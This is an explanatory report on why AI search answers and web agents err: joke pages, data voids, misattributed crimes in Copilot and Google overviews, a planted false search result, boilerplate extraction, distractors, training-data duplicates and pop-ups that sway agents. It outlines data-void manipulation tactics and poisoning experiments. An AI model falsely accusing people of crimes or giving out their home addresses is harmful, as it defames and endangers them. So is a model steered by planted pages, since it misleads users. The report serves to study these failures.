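Another overview suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google attributed this kind of answer to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". According to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*, some of that month's strange answers came from spoof comments about ten years old. Forum readers can judge a comment by its replies and the tone of the conversation. Outside the thread, a joke tip looks much like a sincere one, since both tend to be short, confident and unsourced. Google couldn't simply exclude forums, because they are also a good source of first-hand advice.

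These causes are better documented than most because Google could examine its own system, but the company also had an interest in blaming unusual questions and pages. Google warned in its post that many circulating screenshots were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, so a screenshot from that month is weak evidence on its own. Google did acknowledge the rock and glue answers.

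Google made more than a dozen technical changes in response. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, which should not trigger an overview, and limited the use of satire and humour. It also limited user-generated content in answers where such content could mislead, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question where they had not proved helpful. (Google's stated rate of less than one policy violation per 7 million queries covers harmful or obscene content, so it doesn't count every wrong answer.)

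Most of these changes withhold the overview or avoid certain sources, so the system doesn't need to recognise a joke. This works best when the source is a known comedy site or the question is absurd. A year after these changes, an overview repeated the Cwmbran roundabout story, which met neither condition because it came from a local news site and a question about a town's roundabouts is sensible.

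### Data voids

Google blamed the rock answer partly on a "data void", a topic on which the web has little or no good material. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and few writers had addressed the question seriously.

A search engine ranks pages against one another, so something comes first even when every page is poor. A joke about eating rocks matches a question about how many to eat better than nutrition pages, which rarely mention rocks, or geology pages, which don't discuss meals. The joke deserves its high rank if relevance is the only test, and doctors are unlikely to have written a competing page. Google says it built AI Overviews to show only information that the top web results support, but that rule doesn't help when the top result is the joke.

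The glue answer is harder to explain this way. There is presumably plenty of serious advice about keeping cheese on a pizza, so the system probably had better pages available and chose a bad one.

Data voids existed before AI search, but people could often notice them. Guerra and colleagues point out that a results page full of obscure blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable source, is itself a warning. An AI answer replaces that list with a few fluent sentences and perhaps one or two citations, so the reader may not realize that the system found almost nothing else.

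Guerra and colleagues take their account of data voids from the researchers Golebiewski and boyd, who described five ways that manipulators exploit them:

- publishing false claims about breaking news before reliable reports appear
- coining a new term and writing the first pages about it
- taking over an old term that reputable writers no longer use but people still search for
- keeping two names for the same subject apart, so that each leads to different pages
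- targeting disturbing or loaded questions that reputable sites don't address directly

Some of these gaps also cause trouble without a manipulator. An honest reporter can make a mistake in the first hour after an accident, and a search for an old term can lead to outdated pages. The rock question fits none of the five well, because the only person who had written about it was joking.

Guerra and colleagues measured how easily one page can fill a void. They found or constructed 56 voids, published a single page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The page's content or link appeared in 31% of the tests, and in 42.3% when the page was on a site with medium or high visibility. If the team tested its three levels of visibility equally often, the rate for the least visible sites was about 8%. The services attached a warning to 26.8% of the planted material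 they used or cited. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

These were deliberate attacks, and the team wrote some of the pages with features that attract AI systems, so the percentages don't apply directly to jokes. Visibility probably has a similar effect on jokes, because a search engine has no access to the writer's motive. A joke on an established company's website, as in the rock case, is much more likely to reach an answer than the same joke on a new and obscure site, where it will mostly go unnoticed.

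### A court reporter's byline

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to see how it would handle articles from his culture blog. Copilot instead described him as a 54-year-old who had confessed in court in a child abuse case. It also called him an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. The Decoder describes the incident in *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, which draws on a report by the German broadcaster SWR.

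According to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot's answers expressed regret that someone with such a criminal past had a family. Copilot also gave Bernklau's full address and telephone number, and would plan a route to his home on request.

Bernklau had covered all of these cases as a reporter, and Copilot attributed the defendants' crimes to him. The crimes came from separate trials linked by his reporting, which is the best evidence that his byline caused the error. If Copilot had confused him with another man called Bernklau, it would more likely have given him one person's criminal record.

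Much of the meaning of a byline depends on its position and a single short word, "by" in English or "von" in German. Suppose a court report by a journalist called Ann Lee reaches a model in this form:

> Fraudster confesses to cheating widows Ann Lee The 54-year-old told the court of feeling deeply ashamed

The original page would show the headline in large type, with "By Ann Lee" on a separate line beneath it. Without the layout and the word "by", the name appears between the crime and the confession. Court reports sometimes don't name the defendant, which leaves the reporter's name as the only one available to attach to "the 54-year-old". An author page, where a news site lists everything one journalist has written, could be worse because it puts a single name above dozens of headlines about crimes, which looks rather like a list of that person's offences.

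The error could also have come from training. A model trained on years of court reports may learn that a reporter's name often appears near words such as "abuse" and "confessed". Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) favours an explanation along these lines, and blames the statistical basis of language models for attributing crimes to the reporter who covered them. When someone asks who the reporter is, the model has plenty of text by that person but perhaps very little about them, so even a journalist with thousands of published articles can be the subject of a data void.

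People outside Microsoft inferred both explanations. The match between the accusations and the trials Bernklau covered is well documented, but it doesn't show whether Copilot misread pages it had just retrieved, relied on associations from training, or did both. Clearer bylines would help only if Copilot had misread current pages.

The authorities rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person could count as the author of the statements. The Bavarian data protection office then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations stopped appearing at first, but Copilot repeated them a few days later. AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Copilot Falsely Accuses Journalist Martin Bernklau of Crimes* also reports that Microsoft's attempts to remove them worked only temporarily.

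The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have false information about them corrected or deleted. According to heise, this is difficult with a language model because the developer can only filter or block output about a person, while a search engine can remove a particular result. OpenAI says such a block covers all information about that person, including what is true. Bernklau had wanted to see how Copilot presented his articles, and a complete block would have removed his work along with the accusations. The privacy group noyb had already filed a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority over a similar case.

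heise warns that the same confusion could affect lawyers and judges. Their names also appear on many pages about crimes, usually with only a word or two to explain their role.

### Two men called MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler, was due to play at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, on 19 December 2025. The community cancelled the concert after seeing a Google AI Overview about him. According to iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, the summary contained false claims that he had several convictions, including for sexual assault and internet luring, and was on the national sex offender registry.

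MacIsaac said he later learned that the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that this man appears to live in Newfoundland and Labrador, and that the overview had combined the two men's biographies.

The error arose only when the system combined articles about the other man with pages about the musician. The articles themselves may have been entirely accurate, so checking each one for false statements might not have revealed a problem. To avoid this error, a system has to use clues such as first name, age, occupation and home town to decide whether two pages are about the same person.

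News stories make this harder because they usually give a person's full name once and then only the surname. A snippet from the middle of a story may therefore contain "MacIsaac" and a conviction but no first name. The Globe and Mail's report does this, and at one point refers to "the other Mr. MacIsaac" to distinguish the two men. The musician was also much more famous, so a system that filled in the missing first name with the most common match on the web would probably have chosen his.

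This explanation is also an inference, but some evidence supports it. The Globe and Mail reports that a search combining MacIsaac's name with a town connected to the other man also produced a summary saying he had been convicted of sexual assault. If Google's system was merging the two men, a query that retrieved pages about both would be expected to produce such a summary. Google's public statement was less specific. A spokesperson said that when its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context", the company uses the examples to improve its systems.

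Google removed the false summaries. A search for MacIsaac's name alone stopped returning an AI biography, and the summary triggered by the other man's town also disappeared. These changes don't show whether Google had taught its system to distinguish the two men or had only blocked particular answers.

By May 2026 the results had changed again. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) found that overviews about MacIsaac now mentioned the earlier errors. A search for the other man's offences returned a warning that people had wrongly linked them to the musician. News coverage of the mistake had probably supplied the pages that were missing before, which named both men and explained that they were different people. A less famous victim would probably not get that coverage. MacIsaac made a similar point when he asked whether Google had prevented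 the same thing from happening to "Joe Smith".

The First Nation apologised and said MacIsaac would be welcome to perform there in the future. He told the Canadian Press, in a story carried by CKOM, that he felt afraid when he went on stage a few days after learning of the summary.

### Who is responsible for the summary

MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, seeking at least $1.5 million. He argued that Google was liable as the creator and operator of a defectively designed product, and that it knew or should have known that the overviews could be false. He also argued that using software rather than a human spokesperson to publish the accusations should not reduce Google's liability. MacIsaac ended the case with a notice of discontinuance on 29 July. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports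 that the notice gave no reason, as is usual, and that no court had tested the claims.

The case might have settled whether Google counts as the publisher of an AI Overview in Canada. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that linking to a defamatory page isn't publishing it, as long as the link doesn't repeat or endorse the defamatory material. The defamation lawyer Howard Winkler told the National Post that Google would have trouble relying on this decision, because an overview is Google's own summary of what it found online.

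A Munich court has taken a similar view. It found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, and it treated the overviews as new statements rather than pointers to other websites. The court rejected the argument that users could check the sources themselves. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision.

A federal judge in Illinois allowed part of a comparable case to proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the claims of James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence and attributed this to Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article did not say this. He filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that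 false overviews continued into late September 2026. These claims remain unproven, and the cause of the alleged errors is not established. The cause may be the same kind of confusion as in Bernklau's case, since pages about Keene's FBI work probably discuss other people's crimes.

### One false page at the top of the results

The three incidents show that a misread page can cause a serious error, but not how much difference one page makes when better pages are available. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured this with four invented collections of websites. Across 77 sites, GPT-5 generated 15,476 articles about people, laws and organisations that don't exist. The researchers prepared questions about these subjects and discarded any that GPT-5 answered without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 that a model could not reliably answer from memory.

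Each model could search as often as it liked within a limit of 100 rounds. A search returned ten results with titles, snippets and site names, and the model could open any of the articles. In the test condition, software placed one false article at the top of the first list of results. Everything else stayed the same, and each model attempted every question ten times in both conditions:

| Model | Correct answers with ordinary results | Correct answers with the false article first |
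|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 lost about 72% of the correct answers it had given with ordinary results. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly in either condition.

One question was about the maximum penalty per violation of an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. The correct figure, $2.5 million, appeared in at least four independent articles. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited an invented study, and claimed the lower figure came from an early draft of the law. GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the wrong figure.

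The models didn't respond to the conflict by looking further. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article present and 6.45 without it. The prompt told every model to be sceptical, warned that articles might contain fabrications, and recommended comparing several sources, so a general warning was not enough.

People using the same search tool did much better, answering 98% of questions correctly with ordinary results and 93% when the false article came first. This was a small check on 50 questions from one of the four worlds. Participants also appear to have answered the same questions in both conditions, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. Still, the check shows that the articles were good enough to answer most of the questions.

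Shah and Ozgur changed only one search result, so their experiment is strong evidence that a single page can cause a large loss of accuracy even when the correct answer is easy to find. It can't separate the effect of the page's position from the effect of its content. They suspect that models give too much weight to the first result, but they never placed the false article lower down. They call the top position a "lower bound on vulnerability", but it seems to be an upper bound if the first result has the most influence.

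The article in the penalty example also explained away the correct answer in advance, which gave a model that later found $2.5 million elsewhere a reason to dismiss it. The Onion article and the reports about the other MacIsaac contained no such rebuttal, so the experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary joke or misread name would mislead a model when accurate pages are also available. In a data void, however, there may be no accurate pages.

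The ordinary condition also contained false information. By design, 43% of the invented sites were low-credibility, and the article collections already included plausible false claims, although the paper describes the added article as one false source among thousands of truthful ones. This may be one reason GPT-5 got about a third of the questions wrong before the researchers added anything. GPT-5 is also an older model, and newer ones might be misled less often by the false page.

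Shah and Ozgur present the experiment as an attack because they wrote the false article to deceive and wanted to test what someone could achieve by controlling the first search result. They mention search engine optimisation, paid placement and breaking into the search system as ways to control it. Their work builds on earlier studies of attackers who plant passages in the collections that AI systems search. But the models received only a list of results and the text of the articles, not how the false one had reached the top. An honest mistake that ranked first could have a similar effect if it was equally specific and believable. A news report with a wrong figure would fit that description better than an article about eating rocks.

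Among other remedies, the researchers suggest making models look for several sources that agree and check for contradictions before answering. In the penalty example, that could have led a model to the correct figure, which several articles had reported independently. It would help less with the roundabout story, because its copies all agree.

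## Boilerplate, template text and scanning errors

Even an accurate page about the right person usually reaches a model mixed with other text. Suppose a local news site publishes a short article about a library. Its HTML, invented and simplified here, might look like this:

```html
<nav><a>Home</a> <a>News</a> <a>Sport</a></nav>
<div class="cookie-banner">We use cookies. Accept all</div>
<article>
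  <h1>Harwick library to close on Mondays</h1>
  <p>Harwick library will close on Mondays from 1 March, the council said.</p>
  <div class="more">
    <a>Harwick pool to close for good</a>
    <a>Library fines scrapped in Denby</a>
  </div>
  <p>Opening hours on other days will not change.</p>
  <p>Nothing on this site is legal or financial advice.</p>
</article>
```

A browser would show the menu as a bar and the two related stories in a box at the side. Software that only deletes the tags gives the model this:

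```
Home News Sport
We use cookies. Accept all
Harwick library to close on Mondays
Harwick library will close on Mondays from 1 March, the council said.
Harwick pool to close for good
Library fines scrapped in Denby
Opening hours on other days will not change.
Nothing on this site is legal or financial advice.
```

Only three of the eight lines belong to the article. The sentence about opening hours now follows a headline about Denby, so it could seem to describe the wrong library.

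Real web pages contain a lot of boilerplate. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, describes a live fetch of the Wikipedia article on Da Hong Pao, a Chinese tea. The tool returned about 13,000 characters, beginning with Wikipedia's menu. Several fetches like this can fill a model's context with boilerplate before the model has gathered the evidence it needs.

### How extractors decide what to keep

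A main-content extractor is a program that tries to return the article and drop the rest of the page. It only has access to what the fetcher received, so it can't return text that a script adds later.

Most extractors use simple rules. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a typical set for reading university admissions pages. The software skips elements with class names such as "nav" or "cookie-banner". It removes blocks repeated word for word on many of a site's pages, for example more than half. It also drops or gives less weight to regions with many links per word. On the Harwick page, the software would recognize the cookie notice by its class name and the related headlines by their links, since every word in them is a link. The disclaimer looks like an ordinary paragraph, so the software would have to compare it with other pages on the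 site to recognize it as boilerplate.

The extractor jusText judges each block by its length, its links and its share of very common words such as "the" and "of". *Beyond a Single Extractor* notes that this favours full English sentences. Some newer extractors use small language models instead, such as the one behind *AICC*, in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model labels each block as main content or boilerplate. However, a rule first deletes whole elements such as "header" and "aside", so a byline in a header is removed before the model can label it.

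An extractor can keep junk or delete content, and avoiding one error tends to cause more of the other. The scoring guide in *ReScraper* (2026) grades completeness and cleanliness separately. An extractor that returns the whole page scores well for completeness and badly for cleanliness, while one that returns nothing gets full marks for cleanliness. The ten-word minimum in *SynPlanResearch-R1* would remove all the junk from the Harwick page, but also the headline and the statement about other days, leaving only the sentence about Mondays.

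Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, compared 13 extractors on 1,497 recent web pages. For each page, the benchmark lists short phrases that a good extraction must contain and others, taken from the boilerplate, that it must not:

| Extractor | Boilerplate phrases kept | Content phrases kept |
|---|---|---|
| Goose3 | 2.4% | 49.5% |
| Trafilatura | 6.6% | 69.5% |
| Readability | 7.5% | 67.4% |
| rs-trafilatura | 9.6% | 75.6% |
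| Resiliparse | 22.8% | 74.5% |

Foley wrote rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages, but it also ranked first among the seven extractors with reported results on another 511 pages held back from development. Claude drafted the reference texts and reviewed them before Foley did, so the benchmark partly reflects what a language model classed as content.

The extractors did best on articles. Foley scored them from 0 to 1, deducting for both kinds of error, and Trafilatura got 0.92 on articles but only 0.58 on forums. Many extractors treat any element whose class name mentions comments as boilerplate, which works on news articles but removes the main content of forums. Product pages were harder still, with a best score of 0.67, partly because shops often store descriptions in JSON-LD, which extractors miss if they read only the visible page elements.

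Training an extractor on examples doesn't fully solve this, because it may fail on publishers and layouts that differ from those examples (*PACE*, 2026). The *PACE* system sets up separate rules for each publisher from a few sample pages, which is practical for a fixed list of news sites but less so for a search of the whole web.

### What cleaning does to the answers

Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *HtmlRAG*, measured how the format of a page affects answers. They ran a Bing search for each question, downloaded the pages and gave them to Llama 3.1 70B in four formats. These are the percentages of correct answers on three of their six question sets, each with 400 questions:

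| Format | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 28.0% | 46.8% | 81.5% |
| Plain text | 41.0% | 59.8% | 93.5% |
| Markdown | 39.0% | 57.0% | 92.0% |
| HTML without scripts and styling | 42.3% | 58.0% | 95.0% |

Any cleaning helped a lot, and the choice of cleaned format mattered much less. This is only weak evidence that junk distracts a model, because many of the errors probably came from pages that didn't fit in the model's input. A raw page averaged more than 80,000 tokens, over 90% of them styling, scripts and other code, and the model could accept about 128,000, so it had room for only one or two. The plain-text version also probably still contained menus and cookie notices, since removing tags leaves their words in place.

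Newer work confirms that converting HTML to text matters, though mostly because of what the conversion loses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PIXELRAG*, built a search system over all of Wikipedia and asked it 1,000 short factual questions, with the small model Qwen3.5-4B writing the answers. With one common converter, the system answered 60.7% correctly. Replacing only the converter raised this to 71.6%. Giving the model raw HTML for the retrieved passages lowered it to 59.8%, because the tags made the input 3.8 times as long and used up the space for evidence.

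The team also gave the model screenshots instead of converting the pages. Accuracy was 73.8% with the same type of search model and rose to 78.8% after the team trained the search model on screenshots. The advantage seems to come from tables and layout. The team removed menus and sidebars before taking the screenshots, so the result doesn't show that models can ignore boilerplate in an image.

One question was how many shots on target Inter Milan had in the 2010 Champions League final. Wikipedia gives the number in a table, but the converter reduced the table to a row of empty separators. The team attributed 36.6% of the text system's failures to losses like this. The true share is probably a little lower, because the team counted every case in which none of the top 100 results contained the answer. By that measure, conversion also caused 4–8% of the screenshot system's failures, even though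 that system does no conversion.

More often (55.2% of failures), the right text existed but ranked too low for the model to receive it. Asked when Salvador Dalí's mother died, the text system ranked the summary box from Dalí's article first and the paragraph with the answer twelfth. A summary box is real content, but once software flattens it into a line of names and dates, it matches almost any question about the person. This has much the same effect as keyword stuffing, though the article's editors didn't intend it.

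Poorly matched text can make a model less accurate. On multiple-choice questions about news photographs, the small model got 63.6% right without search and 59.0% with text from news sites. The text search found the correct article in only 16.2% of cases, so the model usually received text from the wrong article.

Cleaning can also remove clues that a particular task needs. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026), an agent that detects fraudulent websites, did about equally well with HTML and Markdown but a few points worse with plain text. The paper suggests that the agent needed the headings and links. Links on a fake bank page may be the best evidence of fraud, even though links in a news article are often junk.

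### Irrelevant sentences

Researchers have also studied distraction with arithmetic problems, where they can add a sentence without changing the answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built many versions of 100 fairly easy problems by adding one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, the model has to work out Jessica's age from Claire's, and the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. They varied the topic of the sentence, the people it named and the size of its numbers.

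OpenAI's models of the time consistently solved at most 18% of the problems they could originally solve when tested across all types of added sentence. This is a strict standard, since a model with a 95% chance of solving each version would get 40 independent versions all right only 13% of the time. Sentences that shared words with the problem caused more errors, while the size of the numbers made little difference. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped.

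Those models are obsolete, but the weakness has only partly gone away. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that irrelevant text led models to choose wrong steps and make arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *DAGGER* (2026) tested Bengali problems. On one set, the score of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% when it had to answer step by step with distractors present. Models trained for longer reasoning did better but still lost 14–20 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens.

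The kind of distractor matters a great deal. In *DAGGER*, the most harmful sentences gave quantities belonging to other people or things related to the problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which reports failures in reasoning models, also used distractors written to echo a problem's details. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) added remarks about unrelated subjects, such as cognitive biases, to simple counting problems. Longer reasoning didn't significantly reduce accuracy on those problems, and the models seemed able to separate the remarks from the problem.

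The strongest models are probably more resistant. In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), 13 ways of distorting the text of maths problems lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while open-weight models' scores fell far more. This evidence is indirect because the distortions changed the problems' wording or layout rather than adding irrelevant facts. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) warns that a steady average can hide individual answers that flip when irrelevant text is present.

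If these results carry over to web pages, the menu and cookie notice on the Harwick page should do little harm to a good model beyond taking up space. The swimming pool headline is the greater risk because it names the same town and also describes a closure.

### Duplicates and templates in training data

Boilerplate in a training collection can appear thousands of times, and a model learns repeated text especially well. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four standard collections for near-duplicates, which made up 3.04% of the documents in C4, 4.86% of the examples in a collection of news sentences, 13.63% of the articles in RealNews and 0.39% of English Wikipedia.

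C4 and RealNews had already been deduplicated, but only by exact matching. C4's cleaning process compared whole paragraphs and also removed placeholder text. RealNews's process compared the first 100 characters of each article, so a reprint with a different dateline was missed.

Exact matching also misses template text. One page in C4 offered roughly six holiday flights a week from Canada to Switzerland and invited readers to book from Halifax to Basel. Another used the same wording for roughly seven flights a week from the United States to Croatia, with a booking from Maui to Dubrovnik. Much of the repeated text that Lee and colleagues found in C4 was identical except for dates and the names of places, businesses or products. The largest group contained 250,933 near-duplicates. A site can generate such a page for every pair of airports on a list without anyone checking that the flights exist.

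The team found near-duplicates with MinHash, which Metales and colleagues later used on news. They also searched for any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once. To do this quickly, they joined the whole collection into one long string and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that followed. This put repeated passages next to each other, so one pass through the sorted list found them all. These passages made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews.

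One 61-word sentence appeared 61,036 times in C4. It reads like filler from a wedding website, with advice about "combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements" and current trends. Another 61 copies were in the part of C4 set aside for testing, where a model can score better by having memorised the sentence.

To measure the effect on models, the team trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt, and the team counted the tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data:

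| Training data | Share of output copied |
|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% |

These figures are for one pass through the data. Removing duplicates cut copying by at least 90% and didn't generally make the models worse at predicting new text. Some copying is fine, since a model should be able to quote a proverb, but Lee and colleagues didn't separate harmless copying from harmful. They also note that attributions often recur across documents, so removing repeated passages could delete the credit line that shows where a text came from while leaving the text itself.

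*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on such cleaned data memorise less. It suggests that some memorisation remains because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates. Boilerplate can also cause false matches. Metales and colleagues' news detector misidentified unrelated articles as copies because of shared login pages.

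### What current training pipelines do

Removing duplicates is now routine. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes it as a standard step and recommends applying it to documents, paragraphs and sentences. Developers of the major open collections also run an extractor, filter the results for quality and remove near-duplicates. Commercial developers publish much less about their methods.

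The choice of extractor strongly affects which pages survive filtering. For *Beyond a Single Extractor*, researchers at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington ran the same raw pages through Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then filtered the results identically. Of the pages that survived with any extractor, 61% survived with only one. Combining the three sets gave up to 71% more text than the standard collection, with no loss of performance on general tests. A second search for duplicates then removed 7–8% of the combined text.

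The choice of text extractor made a large difference on questions about tables that did not show up in general tests. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix that included pages with data tables, then asked them questions about tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's output got 11.9% right, compared with 3.7% for Trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText, which usually deletes tables. An extractor that looks for full sentences can therefore affect a model's skills as well as the individual facts it learns.

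### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Some errors enter a page long before anyone extracts its text. Scanning electron microscopy, a common form of electron microscopy, makes images of very small objects. "Vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't exist, but Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers problems in scientific publishing, found the phrase or a close variant in nearly two dozen papers.

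A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym flagged the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for discussing papers. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then searched for other uses and found a possible source in a two-column article from 1959. The word "vegetative" was in the left column, opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined the two.

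Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also found it in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, where it probably came from a translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

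To test whether language models had learned the phrase, the team prompted them with fragments of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently continued with "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one prompt to a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

The team then compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Witzenberger said that the difference between the older models and GPT-3 helped date the contamination. Many companies train on Common Crawl, which would also explain why Claude 3.5 produced the phrase.

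This is good evidence that some models learned the phrase, but weaker evidence of where they learned it. GPT-3 was also much larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more. The prompts came from the scanned papers, so a model that had memorised the faulty scan could have continued them correctly, in the sense of matching the source.

It is less certain that AI put the phrase into scientific papers. The papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3, and the translation error alone could explain them. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, when researchers had begun using language models to write and translate, but they could also have copied it from each other or made the same translation mistake. Retraction Watch reports that sleuths treat the phrase as a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers, and that one of the papers matched an advertisement for authorship.

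Publishers disagreed about what to do. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024 after finding several problems with it, including nonstandard phrases. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another paper as shorthand for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction.

The newest models in the published tests are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, and both still produced the phrase. Nobody seems to have published the same test on current models. Their training data probably includes some of the many articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense, so they may give the right answer when asked about it. They could still complete an old sentence with it, because a completion test measures which words are likely to come next, not whether the model would say they are correct. Snoswell and colleagues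 note that developers could filter out every page containing the phrase, but this would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

### Glitch tokens

Junk text can also affect how a model reads. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build the list from a sample of text, giving frequent strings their own tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that they usually build it separately from training the model, and with less data. If a username or a scrap of code appears often in the sample, it can get its own token. If the model's training data then contains few or no examples of that token, perhaps because someone cleaned the data more thoroughly, the model never learns what the token means.

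According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), a glitch token in the input can make a model repeat itself, write nonsense or answer something unrelated. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which use the same tokenizer, had 1,827 glitch tokens in common. The Llama 2 models also share a tokenizer but had only 1,070 in common, about a third of the total, so the tokenizer isn't the only cause.

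Glitch tokens rarely appear on ordinary web pages, so they probably cause few wrong answers in search. Developers can't easily replace a tokenizer after training a model with it, because the model has learned that tokenizer's tokens. *GlitchPatch* (2026) therefore leaves the model unchanged and splits the text around a glitch token differently.

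## Pop-ups, adverts and chat messages on an agent's screen

An unrelated headline takes up space and may reduce accuracy when a system only reads a page, but a web agent can also click on it. Pop-ups, adverts and chat messages are particularly hazardous for agents because people write them to prompt action, and they often include a button.

### How an agent picks a button

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent's work as a cycle of observing, planning and acting. The software around the model gives it a screenshot, the page's code or both, along with the user's task. The model names one action, the software carries it out, and the cycle starts again with the changed page.

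*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes two ways the model can specify its target. If the software supplies the page as text, the software numbers every element and the model answers with a number. If the model works from a screenshot, it gives the coordinates of a point on the screen. Some agents combine the two by drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot.

Suppose someone asks an agent for the opening hours of Harwick library, and the site greets visitors with a prize draw. The text version might include these lines:

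```
[12] heading "Win a family swimming pass!"
[13] button "Enter now"
[14] button "No thanks"
[15] link "Opening hours"
```

The right choice is 14, because the prize draw covers the link. But the words "No thanks" have nothing to do with libraries, so the agent has to work out that it must refuse the prize draw to reach the link, and "Enter now" looks more like progress. An agent working from the page's code might also click 15 straight through the box, which a person couldn't do. Ersoy and colleagues saw one agent click elements behind pop-ups, but this can fail if the site requires visitors to close the box first.

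A wrong click also changes what the agent sees next. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a small early misclick can leave an agent in a state it can't recover from. It lists pop-ups, slow connections and trial versions of a page among the harmless variations that can cause such errors.

### Ma and colleagues' 1,198 screens

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, tested what happens when the user and the agent both mean well and the screen contains something irrelevant but not malicious. Each test consisted of a goal and one screenshot, and the model had to name the next action. The team built four kinds of scene:

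| Scene | Screens | Distraction | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 662 | A box on a shop's homepage suggests something else | Decline or close the box |
| Search results | 250 | An invented result among real ones from Google | Click a real result |
| Recommendations | 176 | An invented product among real ones from Amazon data | Choose a real product |
| Chat | 110 | Messages in a Discord window suggest another action | Do what the user asked |

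An answer counted as correct if it served the user's goal, distracted if it followed the irrelevant content, and invalid if it matched no action available on the screen, such as when the model named a button that wasn't there.

The team tested ten models. These are the shares of distracted answers for four of the best known:

| Model | Average of the scenes | Pop-up | Search results | Recommendations | Chat |
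|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 8.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4V | 14.0% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 10.2% | 34.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3% | 11.9% | 3.6% | 21.6% | 20.0% |
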